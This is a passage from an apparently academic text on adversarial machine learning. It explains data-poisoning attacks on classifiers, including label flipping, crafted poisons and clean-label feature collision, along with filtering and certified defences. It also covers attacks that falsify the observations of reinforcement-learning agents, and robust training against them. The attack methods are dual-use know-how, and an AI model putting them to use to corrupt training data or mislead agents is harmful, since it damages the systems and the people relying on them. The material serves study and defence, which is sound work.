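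The last factor describes how the parameters affect the validation loss. The other two describe how the trained parameters shift when the poisoned input changes slightly. The matrix in the middle has a row and a column for every parameter. For a linear classifier of 28 by 28 pixel images it is 785 by 785, but for a network with a million parameters it has a trillion entries. The formula also assumes that training stopped exactly at a minimum, which is rarely true of neural networks. Attackers of neural networks therefore use approximations or avoid the two-level problem.

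### An example on a line

One can solve the problem by hand for a very simple classifier. Suppose the inputs are points on a line, and the classifier assigns each one to the class with the nearer mean. Class A has training points at 0, 1 and 2, and class B has them at 8, 9 and 10. The means are 1 and 9, so the decision boundary is at 5, and an input at 7 gets the label B.

An attacker now adds three points at 10 with the label A. The mean of A rises to $(0+1+2+10+10+10)/6 = 5.5$, and the boundary moves to $(5.5+9)/2 = 7.25$. The classifier therefore labels the input at 7 as A, although the attacker has not changed that input. A test-time attacker would have had to move it by more than 2 to get the same label.

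The poisoning changes the label of every input between 5 and 7.25, including inputs the attacker has never seen. But all six original training points still get the right label, so a defender who checks the classifier only on those points would notice nothing.

If the three added points are at $p$ instead of 10, the boundary is $4.75 + p/4$, so moving them by 1 moves the boundary by 0.25. For larger models, the gradient formula has to compute this dependence. Limiting the number of poisoned points isn't enough to constrain an attacker who can place them anywhere, because a single point at 19 with the label A also moves the boundary to 7.25.

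### Flipping labels

An attacker who can't add points may still be able to change labels, for example through user accounts whose spam reports become training labels. The most extreme point is not always the best one to relabel. On the line, relabelling the point at 8 as A moves the boundary to 6.125, whereas relabelling the point at 10 moves it only to 5.875. The point at 10 raises the mean of A more, but removing it from B lowers the mean of B, which pulls the boundary back.

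With more data, the attacker has more combinations of labels to choose from. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, studied attacks on the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier trained to find a boundary with a wide margin. Its solution depends only on the training points near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, known as support vectors. In one test, the attacker flips 20 of 200 labels, which allows about $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ combinations. Finding the best combination is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, and Xiao and colleagues used approximate searches. The most damaging search builds groups of flips that do more harm together.

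On artificial data with a curved boundary, flipping 20 well-chosen labels raised the test error from 2.5% to 21.75%. On five real datasets, the designed attacks flipped 20% of the labels and raised the error to nearly 50%, no better than guessing. Flipping random labels, or those nearest to or farthest from the boundary, hardly reached 30%. The attacker knew all the training data and the learning algorithm, so these figures describe a worst case.

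A defender would like to know how many flips it takes to change the label of a particular input. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) prove that finding this number is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so they compute lower and upper bounds on it instead. In evasion, the corresponding quantity for a linear classifier is the input's distance from the boundary, which can be computed with one division.

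### Crafting a poisoned example

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) lets the attacker design the poisoned input itself. The attacker copies an example from one class, gives it the label of the other and adds it to the training data. The attacker computes how the validation loss would change with each pixel, moves the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss, retrains the SVM and repeats. The steps have to be small because the formula for how the SVM responds to the changed input holds only while the same training points remain support vectors.

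They tested this on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they show, one poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than flipping its label alone did. The attack gradually changed the image to resemble the class of its false label, for example by straightening the lower part of a 7 until it looked more like a 1. With several poisoned images, the results varied widely between runs, which they attribute to the small samples. An SVM trained on only 100 images of 784 pixels each is also easy to attack.

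### Clean-label poisoning

A human reviewer could catch a 7 with the label 1. Clean-label attacks avoid this risk because every poisoned example has the label that a reviewer would give it. In the attack by Shafahi and colleagues, the attacker picks a target image $t$, for example of a fish, that the classifier should later mistake for a dog. The attacker then takes a base image $b$ of a dog and computes the poison

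$$p = \arg\min_x\ \|\phi(x) - \phi(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|_2^2,$$

where $\phi(x)$ stands for the features that the network computes just before its last layer. The first term moves the poison close to the fish in feature space, so the method is called feature collision. The second keeps it looking like the dog, and $\beta$ sets the balance. A reviewer sees a dog and labels it "dog". Training then turns the boundary so that the poison falls on the dog side, and the fish, which has almost the same features, ends up there too.

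The first attacks were on a network whose earlier layers stay fixed while the user trains a new last layer, a common practice called transfer learning. The task was to separate dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. Each of the 1,099 attacks added one poison image aimed at a different target image, and all succeeded. The boundary turned by 23 degrees on average, but overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. This success rate depends on the last layer having more weights (2,048) than training images to fit (1,801), which let training fit any single poison image.

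When training updated all the layers, one poison was no longer enough. Training changed the earlier layers, which moved the poison's features back to those of its own class but left the target's features where they were. Shafahi and colleagues then used 50 poisons made from different base images and blended the target into each at 30% opacity. With these poisons, the network classified a target bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. It classified target airplanes as frogs in 53% of trials when the targets were chosen at random, and in 70% when they were the ones the network had been least sure of.

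Here the earlier layers changed so that the target's features crossed the last layer's boundary, which hardly moved. In pixel space, the effect is the same as if that boundary had moved, because the set of images that the network classifies as dogs has grown to include the target, an image of a bird.

The attacker doesn't need to know the other training data, but does need to know the network and its initial weights. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collision as reliable when the attacker knows the model. If the victim's network computes different features, the poison may no longer be close to the target.

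### Overall accuracy or one chosen input

The label flips and the crafted digits are attacks on overall accuracy, while feature collision is a targeted attack. The retailer in the spam example needs a targeted attack, because people would soon replace a filter that blocks everything.

An attack on overall accuracy is easier to notice, because the defender can measure accuracy on trusted data. It is also harder to carry out against a neural network. In 2018, Demontis, Melis and colleagues described designing an efficient attack of this kind as an open problem. They mentioned a common belief that networks resist such attacks because they can memorise odd examples without changing their other predictions.

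*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that makes a newly trained network misclassify most clean test images, but the attacker alters nearly all the training data. The motivating example is a social media company that wants to stop others from training models on its users' photos. The attacker trains a network on clean data, runs PGD against it on every training image, and publishes the perturbed images with their original labels. This replaces the two-level optimization problem with a standard evasion attack. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 per pixel, a new network trained on these images classified 6.25% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.56% after clean training and 10% for random guessing. Random noise of the same size only reduced accuracy to 90.52%.

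The effect depends on how much of the training data is poisoned. When 10% of the training images were clean, the network reached 85.34% accuracy, slightly above the 82.30% it reached when trained on those clean images alone. The perturbed images contributed very little, but they no longer lowered accuracy. The method therefore suits a company that wants to make its data useless to others, but not an attacker who controls a small part of someone else's dataset.

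### Links between evasion and poisoning

Fowl and colleagues' results fit Ilyas and colleagues' account of adversarial examples, in which small perturbations contain fragile patterns that predict a class. If PGD perturbs an image of a dog towards "cat" and the label stays "dog", the new network learns to associate cat patterns with the label "dog". It then mistakes clean cats for dogs. Fowl and colleagues found these confusions. The new network fitted 99.99% of the poisoned training images but correctly classified only 6.16% of the clean originals, so the clean images acted as adversarial examples for this network. When they relabelled each poisoned image with the class that the first network predicted for it, the new network's accuracy on clean images rose to 75.69%.

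Evasion and poisoning also transfer between models for related reasons. Demontis, Melis and colleagues approximate the loss under attack as linear in the perturbation. For a perturbation of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$ computed on a substitute model, the increase in the target's loss is then

$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla L\|_2 \cos\alpha,$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient for the target and $\alpha$ is the angle between it and the gradient for the substitute. For evasion, $L$ is the loss on the altered input. For poisoning, it is the validation loss after training, with the gradient from the two-level problem. If the angle is 60 degrees, for example, the attack achieves half of what a white-box attacker would. Apart from the size of the target's gradient and this angle, transfer depends on how much the substitute's loss varies with its training data. If it varies a lot, the attacker may find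 a weakness that exists only in the substitute.

The experiments used images of the digits 8 and 9, and the poisoning attacks added up to 125 crafted points to 500 training images. Models that fit their training data more loosely had smaller gradients and were less vulnerable to both evasion and poisoning than tighter-fitting models of the same type. The best substitute for evasion was usually a loosely fitted model, while the best for poisoning was one that fitted its data about as tightly as the target. The two attacks therefore transfer for similar reasons, but an attacker can't simply use the same substitute for both.

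The third link is a shared defence. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, consider an attacker who may shift each training input by at most $\varepsilon$ and can't change its label. They prove that a classifier's average loss on the original data is never higher than its adversarial loss on the perturbed data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{(x',y)\sim \hat D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x'+\delta),y)\Big].$$

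The inequality holds because every original input $x$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of its perturbed version $x'$, so the maximum on the right is taken over a set that includes $x$. Adversarial training on poisoned data therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss that matters to the defender. The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images after six such attacks, each with a budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Clean training data | Most harmful attack | Least harmful attack |
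|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.62% | 9.40% | 61.35% |
| Training with random noise | 94.26% | 10.52% | 63.36% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 85.18% | 82.84% | 86.74% |

Adversarial training removes almost all of the damage, but it lowers accuracy by more than nine points if the training data isn't poisoned. The loss can be much greater on larger images. Fowl and colleagues cite a drop from 76.13% to 47.91% for an ImageNet network. The guarantee also fails if the attacker's $\varepsilon$ is larger than the defender's, and it doesn't cover flipped labels or new examples with false labels.

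One of the six attacks adds the same random pattern to all images of a class. It takes about 0.1 minutes to compute and reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained in the ordinary way to 10.12%. An attack that approximates the two-level problem took more than five days to prepare and reduced accuracy only to 15.76%. Defenders therefore can't rely on the two-level problem being hard to solve, at least when the attacker can alter the whole training set.

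An attacker can also poison the data to weaken a defence against evasion. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020), the attacker's outer objective is to reduce the certified radius of the trained model. The certificates remain correct for that model, but they cover smaller perturbations.

### Filtering and robust estimation

The most direct defence is to remove suspicious examples before training. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, analysed filters that discard points too far from the centre of their class. They first gave the filter the true class centres, which a real defender wouldn't know. With this filter, no attack they tried raised an SVM's error above 4% on two image datasets, even with 30% poisoned data. They also computed approximate upper limits of 7% and 10% on the error any attack could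 cause. On a dataset of film reviews, however, 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%. Text has many features irrelevant to the label, so an attacker can do more harm with points that the filter doesn't discard.

A real defender has to estimate the centres from data that may be poisoned. In the line example, the false points at 10 are far from A's true mean of 1, but they pull the estimated mean to 5.5. They are then 4.5 away from the estimated mean, while the genuine point at 0 is 5.5 away, so a filter that removes the most distant point removes a genuine one. Steinhardt and colleagues found the same problem on images of the digits 1 and 7. With 30% poisoned data and estimated centres, their attack raised the error to 40%. With 5% or less poisoned data, they could guarantee that the damage stayed small.

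Robust estimation replaces the mean with a statistic that a few extreme points can't move far, such as the median. If the attacker adds two points at 10 to class A, its mean rises to 4.6, but its median is only 2. The boundary is then 5.5 using medians and 6.8 using means. If the attacker adds a third point at 10, half of the class is false. The median jumps to 6 and the boundary to 7.5, which is worse than with means, because a robust statistic works only while genuine points are in the majority.

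Limiting the influence of extreme inputs also doesn't necessarily help against flipped labels. Earlier theorists had recommended SVMs with bounded kernels (the functions an SVM uses to compare inputs) because they prevent any single input from having an unlimited effect. Xiao and colleagues found that bounded kernels gave no protection in their tests, where the inputs were ordinary and only the labels were false.

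Clean-label poisons lie near examples of another class in feature space, even though they aren't outliers in pixel space. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) therefore compares each training example with its nearest neighbours in feature space, where a poisoned frog stands out because it is surrounded by airplanes. An attacker could respond by placing so many poisoned frogs together that they become each other's nearest neighbours.

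### Certified defences

Certificates like those against evasion also exist for poisoning. According to *UTrace* (2024), most of the methods train a large number of models. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) splits the training set into separate parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. It assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself, so adding an example doesn't move the others.

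Suppose there are 100 classifiers, of which 70 vote "dog" and 30 vote "fish". Each added example reaches only one classifier, so it can change at most one vote. After 19 additions, "dog" still wins by at least 51 votes to 49, so the prediction is safe against any 19 added examples, whatever they contain. But if the full training set has 50,000 images, each classifier learns from only 500 and will be less accurate. Nineteen examples are also only 0.04% of the data, and fewer than the 50 poisons that Shafahi and colleagues used.

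The method adapts certificates against evasion attacks that change only a few pixels, replacing the pixels with training examples. One can adapt randomised smoothing in the same way, by randomising the training set instead of adding noise to the input. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) averages the predictions of classifiers trained on random subsets. If only a few examples are poisoned, most small subsets contain none of them, so the attack can change only a limited share of the votes. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) finds that existing certificates of this type are limited to simple schemes, such as random subsets or random label flips. It extends them to several randomisation steps in a row, which allows for more complex attackers.

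Other recent work certifies a single model. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) bounds the effect of any permitted poisoning. Its certificate is sound, meaning that no vulnerable prediction is certified as safe, but some safe predictions may go uncertified. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) removes this gap by expressing the attack and the training procedure as one optimisation problem with some whole-number variables. The paper describes its method as the first general one that gives an exact answer for unmodified training. Such problems can take exponentially long to solve, and the hardness result of Gupta and colleagues suggests that a fast exact method is unlikely even for linear classifiers. For large networks, defenders therefore have to choose between conservative bounds, ensembles that tolerate few poisoned examples, and filters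 without guarantees.

### Evasion and poisoning compared

| | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The input; the parameters stay the same | The training data, and through them the parameters |
| Access the attacker needs | The test input, plus the model or a substitute for it | Some training examples or labels; no access to the test input |
| Predictions affected | Those on the altered inputs | One chosen prediction, or many at once |
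| Persistence | Ends when the attacker stops altering inputs | Lasts until someone retrains the model without the poison |
| Unit of the budget | Change per input, such as 8/255 per pixel | Number or share of examples, sometimes with a limit on the change to each |
| Main defences | Adversarial training, randomised smoothing of the input | Filtering, robust estimation, votes among models trained on different data; adversarial training if the changes to each example are small |

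## Changing what a trained agent observes

Falsifying a trained agent's observations resembles evasion, with the agent's action in place of the label. However, the observations don't come labelled with the right action. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) therefore assumed that the agent plays well. They treated its preferred action as the correct label and looked for small changes to the observation that make it choose another action.

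### The preferred action as the label

Let $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$ be the probability that the agent takes action $a$ when it observes $x$, and let $a^*$ be the most probable action. The loss for the label $a^*$ is $-\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x)$, and the fast gradient sign method gives

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(-\nabla_x \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x)\big).$$

The attacker repeats this calculation for every new observation.

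A gradient-based attack on a deep Q-network (DQN) needs an extra step. A DQN estimates the value of each action and always takes the one with the highest estimate. The probability of that action is exactly 1 and stays at 1 when the input changes slightly, so the gradient is zero. Huang and colleagues therefore converted the values into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the value. For example, two actions with values of 2 and 1.5 get probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38, which vary smoothly with the input. The attacker uses these probabilities only to compute the attack, and the agent still takes the action with the highest value.

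"Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies" reports attacks on agents trained to play the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The agents were trained with DQN or with one of two algorithms, TRPO and A3C, that learn action probabilities directly. Each observation consisted of the last four frames at 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 brightness values between 0 and 1. In many cases, changing each value by at most 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. All three algorithms produced vulnerable agents, and DQN agents tended to be the most vulnerable.

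A change of 0.001 is less than half a brightness step in an 8-bit image, so saving the altered frame as an ordinary image removes the change. An attacker can therefore use such a small change only by altering the numbers just before they reach the network. An attacker who paints a road sign or shines a light at a camera would need to make larger changes.

Huang and colleagues also tried limiting the total change instead of the change to each value. An average of 0.001 per value allows a total change of about 28, enough to turn 28 values from black to white. These attacks did the most damage for a given $\varepsilon$. In one Pong frame, the best attack drew a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball.

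Huang and colleagues found that attacks computed on one agent can also harm another, even though each agent collects its own training data and the two may learn to play differently. These attacks did less damage than white-box attacks, and less still if the two agents were trained with different algorithms. But even those attacks lowered the score considerably in most games. When the limit was on the total change to the observation, they usually worked almost as well as white-box attacks.

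### Choosing when to attack and where to lead the agent

The attacks above treat every frame as a separate image to misclassify. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that this ignores how agents differ from classifiers. An attacker wants to reduce the agent's reward, but many wrong actions have no effect on it. In Pong, for example, the paddle's direction hardly matters while the ball is far away. The agent's actions also affect what happens next, so an attacker can steer it toward a chosen state over several steps.

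An attacker who falsifies fewer frames is harder to detect, but an episode of $L$ steps offers $2^L$ choices of which steps to attack. Lin and colleagues use the agent's own preferences as a guide. They compute

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s)$$

and attack only when $c(s)$ reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose an agent has three actions. When the ball is close, it might give them probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, so $c$ is 0.87. When the ball is far away, the probabilities might be 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, so $c$ is 0.03. With a threshold of 0.5, the attacker acts only in the first case, and then pushes the agent towards the action it likes least.

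In tests on five Atari games, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the score as much, on average, as attacking every step. The method relies on the agent being well trained, because a poorly trained agent's strong preference for one action doesn't indicate that a wrong action would do much harm. It also evaluates each step separately, so it can miss a mistake that seems minor at first but leads to a large loss later.

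Lin and colleagues designed a second attack that steers the agent to a state the attacker chooses. The attacker first trains a model on video of the game to predict which frames will follow a sequence of actions. It then samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted outcome is closest to the target, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats. It then falsifies the current frame so that the agent takes the first action in the resulting plan. After the agent moves, the attacker plans again from the new state, so it can recover when the agent doesn't take the planned action.

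The attack succeeded in more than 70% of trials in three of the five games when the target was fewer than 40 steps away. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly moving enemies make the future hard to predict. Lin and colleagues chose the targets by taking random actions from the starting state and recording the resulting states. The success rates therefore apply to states that random play can reach, which may not include the most harmful ones.

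### A model of the worst attacker

Neither attack is necessarily the worst one possible. To study the worst case, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. It is an ordinary MDP with an added set $B(s)$ for each state $s$, containing the states that the attacker may show the agent instead. The attacker is a function $\nu$ that picks a state $\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$. The agent then takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$, but the reward and the next state still depend on the true state $s$.

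The set $B(s)$ is the attacker's budget, for example all observations that differ from the true one by at most $\varepsilon$ in each coordinate. The attacker picks the observation in $B(s)$ that does the most harm, so an ordinary partially observable MDP, where observations follow fixed probabilities, doesn't cover this case.

For an agent with a fixed policy $\pi$, the value of a state under the worst attacker satisfies a Bellman equation:

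$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde V(s')\Big].$$

The false state $\hat s$ affects only the action probabilities, and everything inside the brackets uses the true state. The attacker minimises over false observations, whereas the agent in the ordinary Bellman equation maximises over actions. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess converges to the solution, since each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

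### An example with three states

Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states, S1, S2 and S3, arranged in a ring. In each state, the agent can stay or move to the next one. It earns a reward of 1 for moving from S1 or for staying in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the attacker may show the agent any of the three states.

Without an attacker, the best policy is to move in S1 and stay in S2 and S3. It earns 1 at every step, so each state has a value of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. An attacker can show the agent S2 when it is in S1, which makes it stay, and show it S1 when it is in S2 or S3, which makes it move. The agent then earns nothing, wherever it starts. An agent that tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to move or stay earns 0.5 on average, so each state has a value of 50. The attacker can't lower this, because the agent ignores what it sees.

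| Policy | Value of S1 under attack | Value of S2 under attack | Value of S3 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in S1, stay in S2 and S3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move with probability 10%, whatever it sees | 61 | 66 | 63 |
| Move with probability 1%, whatever it sees | 43 | 85 | 71 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |

In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is at least as good as every other policy in every state. Zhang and colleagues use the example to prove that this is not always true under attack. Randomness can help, because no deterministic policy in the example is at least as good as the coin toss in all three states.

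Even if policies can be random, there may be no optimal stationary policy, meaning one that depends only on the current observation and doesn't change over time. Always staying has the highest possible value, 100, in S2 and S3. To match this under the worst attack, a policy has to choose to stay for every observation. But it then has a value of 0 in S1, where choosing by coin toss has a value of 50. Every policy is therefore worse than some other policy in at least one state, and the designer has to decide which states matter most.

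A classifier that ignores its input is also immune to changes in that input, but it is useless. Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks behaved this way, giving every image the same label. An agent that ignores its observations can sometimes still do quite well, because it is judged on its total reward and not on whether each action was right.

### How much value the attacker can take

The coin-tossing agent loses nothing because its action probabilities are the same for every observation. Zhang and colleagues prove a more general result about policies whose probabilities change only slightly. If $V_\pi$ is the value without an attacker, then

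$$\max_s\big[V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s)\big] \le \alpha\,\max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big),$$

$$\alpha = 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|.$$

Here $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the action probabilities. For example, if a false observation changes the probabilities of two actions from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.7 and 0.3, the distance is 0.1.

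The constant $\alpha$ is very large when the discount factor is close to 1. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between $-1$ and 1, it is $2(1 + 0.99/0.0001) = 19{,}802$. But all values lie between $-100$ and 100, so no attack can reduce the agent's value by more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only if the total variation distance is below $200/19{,}802$, or about 1%. With a factor of 0.9, the constant is 182, the largest possible loss is 20, and the threshold is about 11%.

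In the three-state example, the policy that is best without an attacker switches between actions with certainty, so the distance is 1. The bound on the loss is then 19,802, but the actual loss is 100. For the coin-tossing agent, the distance is 0, and the bound and the actual loss are both 0. The bound is too loose to predict how much a realistic agent would lose, but it suggests a way to train more robust agents.

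### Training for stable actions

Zhang and colleagues add a penalty, or regulariser, to the training objective. It measures how much the worst permitted false observation can change the agent's action. For a DQN agent with preferred action $a^*$ in the true state $s$, the penalty is

$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s \in B(s)}\ \max_{a \neq a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a) - Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\ -c\Big\}.$$

The inner part is positive if some false observation makes another action look better than $a^*$. Training lowers it until $a^*$ leads by at least a small margin $c$ for every permitted observation. For robots with continuous actions, such as joint forces, the penalty is based on the distance between the actions for the true and false observations.

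Finding the worst false observation is again an evasion problem, which PGD or a similar search can solve approximately. Alternatively, a method called convex relaxation gives an upper limit on the penalty, so that training can't underestimate the worst case. Unlike adversarial training of a classifier, this requires no correct labels, because the reference is the action the agent itself would choose in the true state. The penalty can therefore make a bad action stable too, and the agent still has to learn from rewards which actions are good.

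The table shows average scores in three Atari games, first without an attack and then under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 1/255 per pixel. Pong scores range from $-21$ to 21. The middle column shows agents that trained with attacks on half of the frames, an approach that earlier researchers had copied from work on classifiers.

| Game | Ordinary DQN | DQN with adversarial training | DQN with the penalty (convex relaxation) |
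|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0, then −21.0 | 10.1, then −21.0 | 21.0, then 21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.0, then 0 | 25.4, then 0 | 30.0, then 30.0 |
| BankHeist | 1,308, then 56 | 1,126, then 9 | 1,235, then 1,232 |

Adversarial training lowered these agents' scores without an attack and did not improve them under attack. The harm was greater on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot trained with PPO, an algorithm that learns action probabilities. An ordinary agent scored 3,168 without an attack and 733 under the strongest attack. After training with attacks on half of the steps, the scores were 174 and 42, so the robot had hardly learned to move. An agent trained with the penalty scored 3,523 and 1,403.

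Zhang and colleagues report that training an agent under attack is often unstable. This is probably partly because the agent has no labels that stay correct when its observations are changed, and because the false observations also distort the data it collects.

The attacks used in training were also weak. For PPO, the attacker searched for a false observation with a low estimated value, but such an observation doesn't necessarily make the agent choose an action that is bad in the true state.

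The penalty also makes some certificates possible. In Pong, Zhang and colleagues proved that no permitted change to any frame would alter the agent's action, which guarantees its score. In RoadRunner, they could prove this for only 47.5% of the actions. That doesn't guarantee 47.5% of the score, because a single changed action can take the agent to states that nobody has checked. They consider it impossible to certify the total reward for most tasks because the environment is too complex. A certificate for a classifier doesn't have this problem because it covers a single prediction, which doesn't affect later inputs.

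### Attackers that plan ahead

Zhang and colleagues tested their agents with two new attacks. One changes the agent's action as much as possible at each step. The other estimates the long-term value of each action and leads the agent to take the one with the lowest value. The second attack accounts for the later consequences of a wrong action, but it estimates them as if the agent will act normally afterwards, so an attacker who will interfere again should plan for the whole sequence of interventions.

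The same team removed this limitation a year later. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, treat the attack on a fixed policy as an MDP of its own, as McMahan and colleagues later did for all of an agent's signals. The attacker's action is the false observation $\hat s$, its reward is the negative of the agent's reward, and the next state follows the probabilities

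$$\hat P(s' \mid s, \hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\,P(s' \mid s,a).$$

They trained a second neural network on this problem by ordinary reinforcement learning. The network outputs a change to the observation, which they clip to the permitted size. The table gives average scores of PPO agents controlling four simulated robots.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Strongest earlier attack | Learned attacker |
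|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 |

The earlier attacks made the Ant and HalfCheetah robots stop. The learned attacker made them run in the wrong direction, which gave them negative scores. It also lowered the scores of agents trained with the 2020 penalty more than the earlier attacks did. The Walker2d agent, for example, scored 3,668 under the strongest earlier attack and 2,908 under the learned one. As with one-step attacks on classifiers, testing only with weak attacks had made the defence look better than it was.

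An attacker without access to the agent's parameters or gradients did more damage here than the gradient attacks, although such an attacker has to observe the agent for many steps while learning how to attack it. For classifiers, by contrast, the strongest attacks are usually white-box.

McMahan and colleagues prove that an attacker who knows the environment and the agent's policy can compute an optimal attack in polynomial time, provided that there are finitely many possible rewards or the attacker does not change the rewards. Finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard if the attacker can falsify observations. But an optimal defence takes polynomial time to compute if the attacker cannot falsify observations, the agent can see the full state, and the attacker only wants to do as much damage as possible.

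They illustrate the attacks on a 10 by 10 grid, where the agent has 20 steps to reach a goal in the opposite corner. It earns 1 for each step it spends at the goal and loses 20 whenever it enters a lava cell. Its best score without an attack is 3. The attacker can interfere only in two unmonitored regions near the other corners. False observations trick the agent into entering the lava, which lowers its score to $-100$. Changed actions force it into the lava and lower the score to $-160$. Changes to the true state lower the score only to 0.

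In this case the agent can defend itself perfectly by taking a path between the two regions, which still earns 3 under the strongest attack. A classifier has no equivalent defence because it can't choose which inputs it receives.

### Training with a planning attacker

Keeping an agent's actions stable when its observations are perturbed doesn't protect it if its plan is only good when it can see clearly. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* gives the example of an agent that can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. The short bridge is better with good visibility, but the wide one is safer in fog. Making the agent's steering less sensitive to its observations doesn't teach it to take the wide bridge.

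Zhang and colleagues (2021) show the same weakness in a small grid with traps, where the agent uses a table instead of a neural network, so the weakness can't come from a network's errors. The attacker could shift the agent's apparent position by only one cell, yet it repeatedly made the agent walk into a trap. Using an agent with a memory of just eight internal states almost eliminated the damage from this attacker. Memory helps because the current observation may be false, and earlier observations and actions contain more information about the true state.

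For the simulated robots, they trained the agent and the attacker in turns, keeping one fixed while the other learned. They also tested an agent with a recurrent network, which gives it memory. The next table shows the results for the Ant robot. The worst score is the lowest under six types of attack, including the learned one.

| Training method for Ant | Score without an attack | Worst score under attack |
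|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5,687 | −872 |
| PPO with memory | 5,696 | −513 |
| Learned attacker, no memory | 4,894 | 33 |
| Learned attacker, with memory | 5,612 | 716 |
| Penalty for unstable actions, no memory | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| Learned attacker, memory and penalty | 5,359 | 3,765 |

Neither memory alone nor a learned attacker alone helped much. The penalty did more than either, but the combination was best and lowered the score without an attack by only about 6%. These results suggest that the Ant agent had both weaknesses, an oversensitive network and a plan that depended on accurate observations. Adversarial training worked much better once the attacker in training could plan, so its earlier failure did not mean the idea was wrong for agents.

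Training the agent and attacker in turns is slow because the attacker needs its own experience in the environment. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) avoids this by deriving an attacker from what the agent has already learned. This is possible because the attacker's value function is the negative of the agent's value function under attack. The method builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience and so needs fewer steps in the environment.

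The paper tests two versions. VALT-SOFT represents the attacker as a probability distribution over false observations, with higher probabilities for more harmful ones. VALT-EPS mixes random noise with the most harmful observation a gradient search can find. Each table cell gives the score without an attack, followed by the lowest average score under eight attacks, four of them by learned attackers.

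| Robot | Ordinary SAC | SAC with the 2020 penalty | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10,985, then −51 | 6,350, then 2,026 | 6,027, then 4,647 | 5,881, then 3,584 |
| Hopper | 3,199, then 2,979 | 3,237, then 2,947 | 3,297, then 3,212 | 3,228, then 2,986 |
| Walker2d | 5,866, then 337 | 5,840, then 5,180 | 5,901, then 3,442 | 5,604, then 4,981 |
| Ant | 6,583, then −1,953 | 6,790, then 68 | 6,332, then 1,487 | 6,719, then 2,757 |

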